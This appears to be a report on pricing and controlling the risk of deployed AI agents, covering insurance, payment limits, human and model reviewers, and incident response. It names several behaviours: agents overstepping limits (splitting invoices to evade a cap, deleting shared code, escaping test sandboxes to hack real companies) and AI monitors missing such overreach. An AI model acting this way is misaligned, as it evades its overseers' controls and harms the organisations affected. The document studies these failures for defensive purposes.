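Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk and lose customers if they overcharge for it, so their policies are a useful check on whether anyone can price an agent's risk. Many insurers have limited their exposure to AI. In 2025, W. R. Berkley introduced an exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and trustees. It removes coverage for losses from almost any use of AI. AIG told Illinois regulators that claims related to generative AI were likely to increase.

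Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, followed in January 2026 with three optional exclusions for general liability policies. These policies cover a business when it injures people, damages their property, or harms them in other ways such as defamation. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest exclusion removes cover for all these harms when they arise from generative AI. Another removes cover only for defamation and similar injuries, and the third applies to bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work. In July, Verisk did not yet know how many insurers were adopting the exclusions.

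Verisk defines generative AI to include any model that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. This would cover the model in any agent. But the exclusions would make little difference to the imaginary company, because money sent to a fraudster is neither an injury nor damage to property. The company would more likely claim on a crime or cyber policy.

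A company might have trouble claiming on a cyber policy for a loss caused by its agent, because most of these policies are written for losses caused by a particular security event, such as a break-in. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has permission to repair weaknesses in a company's network. If the agent exploits a weakness and exposes sensitive data, there may be no hacker and no unauthorised access at the outset. Some insurers may also decide that an expensive decision by an agent that worked as designed is not a cyber loss.

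The exclusions do not prove that agents are especially dangerous. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal that underwriters who could not exclude AI might refuse to insure a customer at all. Other insurers are keeping AI within their existing policies. QBE regards AI as an amplifier of cyber risk, and Marsh argues against broad exclusions because AI will become impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss. Many policies currently neither include nor exclude AI. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may come from such policies, whose premiums were set without accounting for agents.

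### What underwriters measure when they do sell cover

The oldest specialised insurance covers models with a narrow task and a long record. Munich Re, a reinsurer, issued its first AI policy in 2018 for a model that detects fraud. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes how the company prices such policies. The company first examines how the developer built the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data, drift and poor update procedures. It then uses past performance data to estimate how often the model will fall short. The premium depends on the model's quality and the stability of its performance.

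Fraud detection is close to what the older methods require, because a detector makes the same kind of decision very many times and the bank eventually finds out which payments were fraudulent. Munich Re also insures generative models. In February 2026 it joined the insurer Mosaic in offering up to 15 million dollars or euros of cover for "defined AI performance failures" (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). The definition matters because an insurer can measure a failure rate only after somebody has specified what counts as a failure, which is much easier for a missed fraud than for everything an agent might do with a mailbox and a payment tool. Notes for an episode of the podcast Data Science Conversations list the remaining difficulties for Munich Re's cover as limited historical data, concept drift and the build-up of risk when several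 clients use similar models.

Insurance policies written for agents rely more on tests and controls. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, combines a standard called AIUC-1 with audits and insurance. When AIUC launched, Fortune (2025) reported that auditors would try to make agents fail, leak data or act dangerously, and that the price of insurance would reflect how safe the agent proved. Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard has more than 50 controls and that AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits.

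The quarterly tests are a sensible way to deal with changes in the agent, but Zeltser finds other weaknesses. AIUC-1 does not define an agent, so the seller decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. AIUC also writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that depends on them. Zeltser compares this with the way credit-rating agencies took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would bear the losses if they certified unsafe agents. That gives AIUC a reason to test carefully, but only for losses up to each policy's limit.

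Cyber underwriters ask simpler questions. In Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance*, the analytics firm CyberCube says insurers consider whether agents have only the access they need, whether something checks them before a high-impact action such as deleting data, and whether the company can detect abnormal behaviour. The answers help an underwriter separate better customers from worse ones and estimate how large a loss could become, but they don't yield a probability.

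The market is still growing. In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell launched a separate agent liability policy for small and medium-sized businesses, aimed at losses outside standard cyber and general liability cover, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*. Such policies don't show that insurers can estimate the risk accurately, because an insurer that is unsure can charge more and promise to pay less. The customer bears any loss above the policy limit.

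### Replacing the missing figures

A company that cannot wait for a long loss history can ask experts. In structured expert judgement, several specialists separately give a range for each quantity, and an organiser tests them on questions with known answers before combining their estimates. This helps when records are thin, because specialists can draw on related failures elsewhere. However, it does not create new evidence, and specialists in a new technology may all have the same blind spots.

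The Lloyd's survey shows why the structure is useful. The association averaged its members' answers into two scores out of five, one for how plausible a loss was and one for its size, then multiplied them. For system downtime caused by an AI malfunction, the average size score was 2.87, which the association labels "minor". Yet a quarter of the respondents thought such a loss might reach a policy's full limit, while more than a third expected it to be around 15% of the limit. The average does not show this disagreement, which an underwriter would want to understand. No scenario in the published analysis had more than 19 responses, and the association says its ratings are not based on actuarial calculations.

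Staged release produces evidence from real work, so it helps with both thin records and unrepresentative tests. The company might start with 1,000 live invoices and a limit of $100 on each payment. Even if every payment were wrong, it would lose at most $100,000, and a careful company would stop long before that. If it found no errors, it could continue to 10,000 invoices. If those were also free of errors, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the error rate at 0.03%. The company would have to check these payments thoroughly, because an undetected error would be counted as a correct payment. Fraudsters may also ignore an agent that can pay only $100 and return when the limit rises, so a good record at one stage does not show that the next will be safe.

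Continuous monitoring mainly addresses change. The Edinburgh Futures Institute recommends tracking inputs, outputs and the outside services a system depends on, setting clear targets for accuracy and safety, and preparing to restore an earlier version quickly. If the invoice agent begins to accept twice as many delivery charges the day after a model update, the company can return to the old version that afternoon instead of discovering the problem at the annual review. Monitoring also records behaviour in real use, including behaviour a model might not show in a test. However, somebody must have chosen to measure the thing that goes wrong, and the first harmful action may be over before anyone notices.

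Scenario analysis suits failures that many agents share. Managers assume the failure has happened and work out the consequences, without first agreeing on how likely it is. The imaginary company could ask what it would do if the model behind its invoice, refund and IT agents became unsafe to use for a week. It might find that nobody remembers how to process refunds by hand. Trout and colleagues describe a severe AI event that causes about $100 billion in direct losses. Rosanes stresses that this is a scenario, not a forecast, and that critics point to AIUC's commercial interest in selling specialised cover. The figure can still help an insurer judge whether it would survive such an event.

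For losses too large for insurers, CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on liability for nuclear accidents. Trout and colleagues are more optimistic about the private market, which they argue could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates on matters such as incident data and catastrophe models. Shared incident data would also help a company whose own incident record is short.

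### Limiting the loss instead of estimating its likelihood

The remaining option is to restrict what the agent can do, so that the company can accept the worst outcome however likely it is. The Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes a companion report on agents that begins its ten principles with least privilege, ahead of testing and monitoring. For the invoice agent, a simple formula gives the largest possible loss from wrong payments:

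maximum loss = daily payment limit × days until somebody stops the agent

With a payment limit of $10,000 a day, the company would lose at most $30,000 per failure if it always noticed the failure within three days, and one such loss would use up its risk appetite for the year. If it checked payments only once a month, the same limit would allow a loss of about $300,000. The company can test the payment limit as ordinary software and measure how quickly its staff find planted errors. Both are much easier than estimating how often a language model will misbehave.

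This approach helps with all four difficulties. The company can set the limit without a loss history. As long as the agent cannot change the limit, it still holds after a model update or if the model behaves differently outside tests. The approach helps less with shared failures. If 1,000 companies had the same daily limit and their agents failed together, each would lose no more than $10,000 a day, but an insurer that covered them all could owe $10 million for the first day alone.

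A low limit delays genuine invoices. The formula also works only for harm that software can count and cap. A single email could disclose a supplier's bank details or a confidential contract, and stopping the agent the next day would not undo the disclosure. The company can withhold files the agent does not need, but somebody must still judge how likely the agent is to leak the files it has to read.

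## Do human approval and separation of duties still restrain an agent?

A payment limit holds even when someone misjudges a payment. No such limit exists for many other harms, so companies rely on a second opinion, using two controls that were designed for people. Either a person approves what the agent proposes, as at Singapore's checkpoints, or a different party checks the work, as COSO's principle of separating duties requires.

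### Why a second employee restrains the first

A colleague who checks an invoice clerk's work has different habits and knowledge, so the two seldom misread an invoice in the same way. A dishonest clerk who asks the colleague to help with a fraud risks being reported. Both could lose their jobs if an auditor found a false approval, so each has a reason to do the work properly.

If an agent replaces the clerk, the colleague who checks the work still has separate knowledge and a job to lose, but must now stay alert while checking a system that is nearly always right. If another agent replaces the colleague too, the threat of losing a job no longer applies to either role, and the control depends on whether the two models make different mistakes.

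### People who approve nearly everything

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias, the over-trust that Singapore's guidance warns about. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

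Other experiments found less bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online gig workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested specialists on tasks that matched their work. The head of accounts payable, who knows the suppliers and has to explain any losses, is more like these specialists, but so were the radiologists. Experience only reduced the drop in the radiologists' accuracy from about 60 percentage points to 37.

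Until August 2026, the coding agent Claude Code by default asked users for permission before running most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high rate does not prove users were careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did not know which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. At three minutes an item, the person reviewing uncertain matches in the earlier reconciliation example would reach the fiftieth in two and a half hours.

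The testers had less at stake than most approvers because they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing manual approval with "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions. The second model blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) agreed that constant approval requests wear people out, but he pointed to the 11% it missed and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

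Using both controls would have added little. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the model missed. If the testers and the model had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16. A company that required approval from both would have blocked 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the model alone.

People pay more attention when an agent asks them fewer, broader questions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Many of the rejected plans probably had problems of quality rather than safety, so the 39% figure suggests that people read the plans but doesn't show that they catch dangerous ones.

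A company can also ask reviewers to decide before they see the agent's recommendation, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists among the measures that reduce over-reliance. For example, the head of accounts payable could work out what the company owes on an invoice before seeing the agent's figure. This takes nearly as long as processing the invoice by hand, so it makes most sense for the largest payments and a sample of the others.

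### Approving every step or stepping in

A person can also let the agent work and intervene only when something looks wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this being "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", where the person approves each decision.

As users gain experience, they tend to rely less on approvals and interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (the work it does between starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concluded that experienced users still oversaw the agent but did so differently. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports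 that 30.8% of surveyed software practitioners said they reviewed an agent's changes step by step.

The reasons for the interruptions make Anthropic's conclusion less reassuring. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These users were mostly trying to get a better or faster result, and could still have overlooked a dangerous action. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, human involvement was also less common in harder work, with people having some involvement in 67% of actions on complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones.

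Intervening works only if the person notices a problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do, using 36 participants who completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they corrected the fault in just 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code four or five out of five. Skill in the programming language helped, but experience with AI agents did not.

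In two other tasks, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the fault. Participants who had just seen such a failure found half of the hidden faults in the next task. Those who completed a faultless task in between found only 1 in 11. The groups were small, but the result suggests that a company cannot count on one incident to keep its staff watchful for long.

A person must also have time to act. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and the invoice agent's payment leaves as soon as the payment system accepts it. The company could hold all payments until four in the afternoon so that the head of accounts payable can review the day's list and cancel anything strange. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, has a "watch mode" that requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research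 Priorities* (2026). This mode can't ensure that the person supervising notices a problem.

### Whether two models make different mistakes

Companies can avoid human fatigue by having a second agent check the invoice agent's work. The number of mistakes that remain depends on how many the second agent misses.

| Checker | Share of the agent's mistakes it misses | Mistakes that get through | Per 10,000 invoices |
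|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2% | 200 |
| Makes its mistakes independently of the agent | 10% | 0.2% | 20 |
| Tends to make the same mistakes as the agent | 60% | 1.2% | 120 |

The two checkers could be equally accurate overall. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula that shows why. If one model is wrong on a share *a* of cases and another on a share *b*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then:

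share that both get wrong = *ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

With *a* = 2% and *b* = 10%, this comes to 0.2% + 4.2% × *ρ*. If the errors are independent, *ρ* is zero and 0.2% of invoices go wrong despite the check. A correlation of only 0.24 raises that to 1.2%. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between the written answers of different models. Their models classified simple claims as true or false, so the correlation for invoices could be higher or lower, but the bottom row of the table is realistic.

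*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a larger set of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. A company that upgrades both its agent and its checker may therefore have fewer mistakes in total, but the checker may miss a larger share of those that remain.

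Adding checkers helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth only about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth four to six independent votes on the same kind of question, which suggests that people also share mistakes, but less than models do.

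The evidence on whether a company should choose a checker from a different developer is mixed. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of a different model family. Models tended to accept solutions that resembled their own reasoning. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in software and documents written by one model. One review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by that model. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer.

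Gorbett and colleagues found almost no benefit from pairing models of different families. When they read the models' judgments from their internal activity, such pairing lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the activity, that share rose slightly.

A company can test its own pair of models by collecting 50 mistakes that the invoice agent has made and counting how many the checker accepts. A checker whose errors are independent of the agent's should accept about 5, while one that shares the agent's weaknesses should accept about 30. A general accuracy test would not distinguish the two checkers.

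The company can also make the checker more independent by giving it different information from the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. The agent's explanations therefore cannot persuade the reviewing model to make a bad decision, and text planted in a web page cannot directly manipulate both models. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewing model performed worse when it was also shown the explanations and the material the agent had read.

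That version still missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some work was not consent to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic warned that auto mode should not replace careful human review where mistakes would be serious.

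### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Separation of duties can also backfire when each agent focuses only on its own part of the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents that ran on the same model. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message one another.

In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the researchers could see which goal the agents favoured. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software built by teams than for software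 built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

In another task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers without promoting misinformation. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. So a company cannot predict a team's behavior from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

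Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, an effect known from studies of bystanders who fail to help when others are present. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, less likely to discover that it was harmful, and less likely to try to fix it when they did. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but for the recommender they consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The researchers used a Claude model to identify these behaviours in the records, and they tested only Anthropic's models.

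Several obvious remedies did not reliably help in the sepsis task:

- giving each programmer a reviewer, even one with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system
- telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety
- requiring agents to report safety concerns to the manager
- adding a group chat, although this helped somewhat with the two newest models

Two measures worked better. In one, the manager appointed one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the finished system and free to change any file. In the other, the manager wrote a safety specification and gave it to everyone before dividing the work. Using both was the most reliable approach. It brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent, but left one model 8 points short in the recommender task. The specification did not lead the agents to test more, so it seems to have worked by making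 their individual decisions more cautious.

A safety lead agent that can change any file has the kind of power that separation of duties is meant to prevent. If an attacker hijacked it, the team's structure would not limit the damage. A company using agents to handle invoices could let the lead stop any payment but not make one. Srinivasan and colleagues tried something similar by letting the manager reject each programmer's work on safety grounds, and it did not reliably help. That result may not apply to payments, because stopping a wrong payment is usually enough, while a faulty program still has to be repaired.

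### Who bears the consequences

Economists analyse delegation as a principal-agent problem. The principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent, such as an employee, who knows more about the work and may have different interests. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) lists the usual remedies. Employers can monitor the work, defer part of the pay or share profits, and rely on employees' concern for their own reputation. Legal liability gives employees another reason to take care.

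Most of these remedies work because the clerk wants to avoid the consequences. An AI agent earns no salary and has no money to pay damages. The company can replace it, but cannot count on the threat of replacement to make it careful. Monitoring still works to some extent, although *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that it may fail when agents act very fast or in ways people do not expect.

The consequences must therefore fall on the people and companies behind the agent, and are most useful when they fall on whoever could have prevented the failure. If the invoice agent leaks salary data because the company gave it the entire mailbox, the company should bear the loss, since it could have restricted access. If the model ignores clear instructions, its developer is better placed to correct it. Many failures will have both causes, and the company and the developer will disagree about how to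 divide the loss.

The manager who decides how many requests each reviewer receives has more power to prevent a mistaken approval than the employee who clicks "approve". Discipline can still influence the employee, who has a job to lose. But if people refuse only one dangerous command in twenty after 50 requests, punishing one reviewer will do little to prevent the next reviewer's mistake.

Training and permissions can partly replace incentives. Developers reward good behaviour during training, and this affects every copy of the model, whereas a bonus influences one employee. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is unclear, and Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Permissions reduce the need for incentives by removing opportunities for harm, such as the ability to change a supplier's bank details.

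Some failures would also persist even if an agent responded to pay. Anthropic has internally logged incidents in which one agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction and another tried to alter a live database. The company attributes these to agents that were too eager to help. Economic incentives mainly address laziness and self-interest, and a bonus for finished work could have made these agents more eager. *Governing AI Agents* also draws on the law of agency, which deals with what the principal authorised and so fits these incidents better.

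Training is still only a partial substitute, because models that behaved well alone behaved worse in teams. Only the developer can correct a fault in the model, and losing one customer gives a large developer little reason to do so.

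## What changes in incident response when the agent itself is the source?

Payment limits, approvals and second checkers all fail sometimes. The organisation then has to stop the agent, repair the damage and tell the people harmed. Security teams call this work incident response, and they developed it for break-ins by outsiders. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test broke into real companies' systems without any outsider directing them. In October, US agencies issued guidance for incidents in which the agent itself is the source.

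### A cycle built for break-ins

Incident response became an organised discipline after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, knocked much of the early internet offline in November 1988. *We're Still Running 1990 Incident Response in a 2026 World* (Trent, 2026) reports that Carnegie Mellon University set up a response centre afterwards and that NIST published its first guide in 1991. NIST's later guide, SP 800-61, divided the work into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity.

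Suppose a thief uses a stolen password to install malicious software on the server that holds the imaginary company's supplier files. The company has prepared by keeping logs, backups and a list of people to call. A monitoring tool notices a login from an unusual place. Staff disconnect the server, delete the malicious software, change the password and restore the files from an earlier backup. Afterwards they work out how the thief got the password and add a second login step.

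NIST rewrote its incident response guide, SP 800-61, in April 2025. Trent explains that the old response cycle assumed incidents were fairly rare, narrow in scope and usually over in a day or two. The new edition follows NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general list of security outcomes grouped under six functions. Govern, identify and protect cover preparation. The other three are detect, respond and recover, and reporting is part of the last two.

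Both versions treat a computer system or its data as the target. NIST introduced an earlier edition by describing the "chaotic first minutes when a computer system is under attack". CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) gives civilian agencies procedures for incidents that affect their systems, data and networks. An agent can also be a target, for example if a thief steals its credentials, but the procedures fit less well when an agent causes harm without having been attacked.

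### Where the cycle strains

At a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued that the old incident response cycle still works for agents but has a weak point in each phase (NIST's programme, *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*). Lambros was discussing attacks on AI systems, but the same weak points matter when there is no attacker.

Detection is harder because the warning signs may be in the model's reasoning. If the invoice agent splits a $9,000 invoice into two payments of $4,500, the payment system records two ordinary payments below the $5,000 limit. The agent's working text may show that it split the invoice to avoid the limit, but someone has to monitor that text to catch it.

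To contain an agent, a company has to focus more on restricting its authority than on cutting its network connection. Staff can isolate malware by unplugging the infected server, but an agent that pays invoices may run on a supplier's computers, so the company would do better to revoke its access token. The company also has to choose when to stop the agent. If staff stop it after it pays an invoice but before it records the payment, whoever takes over the work may pay again.

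Investigators need a record of each run's inputs, settings and tool results. Lambros wants organisations to start keeping this record before an incident, because they cannot reconstruct it afterwards.

Recovery is the part of incident response that changes most. Restoring a hacked server from a clean backup removes the attacker's software. But when an agent has evaded its payment limit without outside prompting, there is no malicious software to remove, and a fresh copy with the same model, instructions and permissions may do it again. Before restarting the agent, the company has to change one of these or strengthen the checks around the agent.

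Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services told the workshop that incident response for agents follows the old planning cycle, but with new assets, failures and people, such as machine-learning engineers who may never have taken part in a response. Saul (2026) advises organisations to decide before an incident what they can isolate without stopping essential work, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. For the invoice agent, the company might plan to suspend payments at once but let the agent keep matching invoices to orders.

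### What counts as a control incident

At the same workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed dividing AI incidents into attacks on an AI system's security (including prompt injection) and harm from misuse or malfunction. The second category is broad enough to include both spies who use an agent to attack a government and a chatbot that invents facts.

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), defines a narrower category, the "control incident". In a control incident, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to set the scope of the task or keep the agent under human oversight. These measures can be implicit. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The action need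 not affect anyone outside the organisation.

A control near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The agencies distinguish cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network on its own initiative. But a control incident need not involve computer security, for instance if an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery in a way its operator did not allow.

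A hijacked agent does not meet the definition, because the agencies count an action as instructed if it was caused by an adversary's prompt injection or by a backdoor deliberately built into the model. The table applies their definitions to the invoice agent.

| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the agent's token and reads the supplier files | Yes | No; the agent did nothing |
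| Text hidden in an email leads the agent to pay for chairs that never arrived | Yes | No; an outsider directed the payment |
| The agent splits an invoice to avoid its payment limit | Not necessarily | Yes |
| The agent breaks into a supplier's system to find a missing delivery record | Yes | Yes |
| The agent tries to raise its own limit, and the payment system refuses | Possibly | Probably a near-miss |
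| The agent misreads an invoice and pays $840 instead of $480 | No | Probably not; it broke no control |

The repair depends on whether the agent was hijacked or acted without anyone's instruction. After a hijacking, the company needs to find the planted text and block its sender. If the agent acted uninstructed, the company needs to examine the model and the limits around it. But staff who discover a wrong payment may not know for days which happened, so they should stop the agent the same way in either case and classify the event later.

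Some events will still be hard to classify. A supplier might write "please settle our whole account today" with no bad intent, and the agent might pay five invoices that nobody had approved. This would be a control incident, because the supplier is neither the operator nor an adversary. If the supplier had wanted the agent to skip the approvals, it would be a hijacking. An organisation that wanted to report few control incidents could record doubtful cases as hijackings, so anyone comparing organisations would need the counts of both.

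The agencies also describe control incidents inconsistently. In announcing the guidance, NSA (2026) said that these incidents have "real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. Unlike the joint definition, that wording would exclude an agent that escapes its limits without affecting anything, and it would seem to include a hijacked agent.

Both versions set a much lower threshold than earlier work on emergencies. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) covers failures of oversight that lead to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences, which would not include a split invoice. Including small events gives organisations more cases to learn from, though the agencies do not define "significant" and leave a scale for scoring severity to future work.

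### The ten practices

The guidance is voluntary and is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. According to the guidance, it may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. It has ten practices in five stages. The right-hand column shows how the imaginary company could use them.

| Stage | Key practices | Possible use for the invoice agent |
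|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Build organisational and staff readiness | Let the agent reach only the systems it needs, and rehearse switching it off |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Look for split invoices, and plant one occasionally to test the alarm |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence; 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Save the records of the run and revoke the agent's token |
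| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Confirm that the payment system now refuses split invoices |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly | Tell suppliers what happened to their money or data |

NIST, NSA and CISA built the practices on existing security guidance and cite the relevant parts of the Cybersecurity Framework by code. Under the first practice, they list ten technical controls and give codes for eight. Some of those eight are familiar controls, and others apply an existing code to a new problem.

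| Control | Existing reference | What is different for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent only the access its task requires | PR.AA-05, on access permissions | Very little; this is least privilege |
| Allow network connections only to approved addresses, through a monitored gateway | PR.IR-01, on protecting networks | Very little |
| Restrict channels for copying the model or running it unmonitored | ID.RA-05, on assessing threats; PR.IR-01 | The system under control might copy itself |
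| Expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often | ID.RA-05; ID.RA-06, on choosing responses to risk | The organisation's own software may exploit its mistakes |
| Build ways to block or terminate activity quickly | RS.MI-01, on containing incidents | Staff may need to stop many agents at once |
| Set out responses to defined scenarios and enforce them automatically | SP 800-61, with no framework code | Software acts before a person has read the alert |
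| State the task's scope, limits and rules of engagement in the instructions | None | The model has to interpret the rules and follow them |

Only the control that relies on the agent's cooperation has no reference, so the organisation still needs the network limits in case the agent ignores its instructions.

The second practice calls for severity scores, drills, a channel through which outsiders can report incidents, and partnerships with independent auditors and evaluators. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR, and ask why the companies do not use established incident-response firms. Those firms know how to trace a break-in, but a group like METR is better placed to judge why a model behaved as it did.

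### The test incidents of summer 2026

Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites. One victim was Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other AI developers. Meta's case became public in August, in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google's became public in September, when The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* that Google had confirmed the hacks.

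Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September and reviewed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models were taking cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described their environment as simulated, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

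Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning at odds with how it wants its models to act. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. UK government testers reported a separate case.

The models' actions can be called uninstructed even though their operator wanted them to attack something, because the operator intended them to attack only simulated targets and the agencies' definition covers implicit limits on a task. The agencies also name the exploitation of a misconfiguration "introduced by human error" as a possible control incident, so an operator's mistake does not take an event outside the definition.

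Preparation offered the best chance of preventing the break-ins. If the network had allowed connections only to the simulated targets, the models could not have reached anything else, however they interpreted their surroundings. The same configuration error might have disabled that restriction too, which is why NIST, NSA and CISA want organisations to test their controls before using them. A simple program could try to reach an outside address before each test and cancel the test if the connection succeeds.

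Clearer instructions would have been a weaker safeguard. The operator could have named the permitted targets and told the models to stop at any sign that a system was real. That would have removed one justification for continuing, but a model that discounts such signs may never apply the rule.

Detection should have been easy in this setting, because any connection from an isolated test to an outside address means something has gone wrong, and spotting it doesn't require interpreting the model's reasoning. Yet Johnson reports that experts found technical controls and outside monitoring lacking in the companies' test environments. Many of the companies' own researchers thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred. That number is speculative, but better monitoring would have let them confirm it or rule it out.

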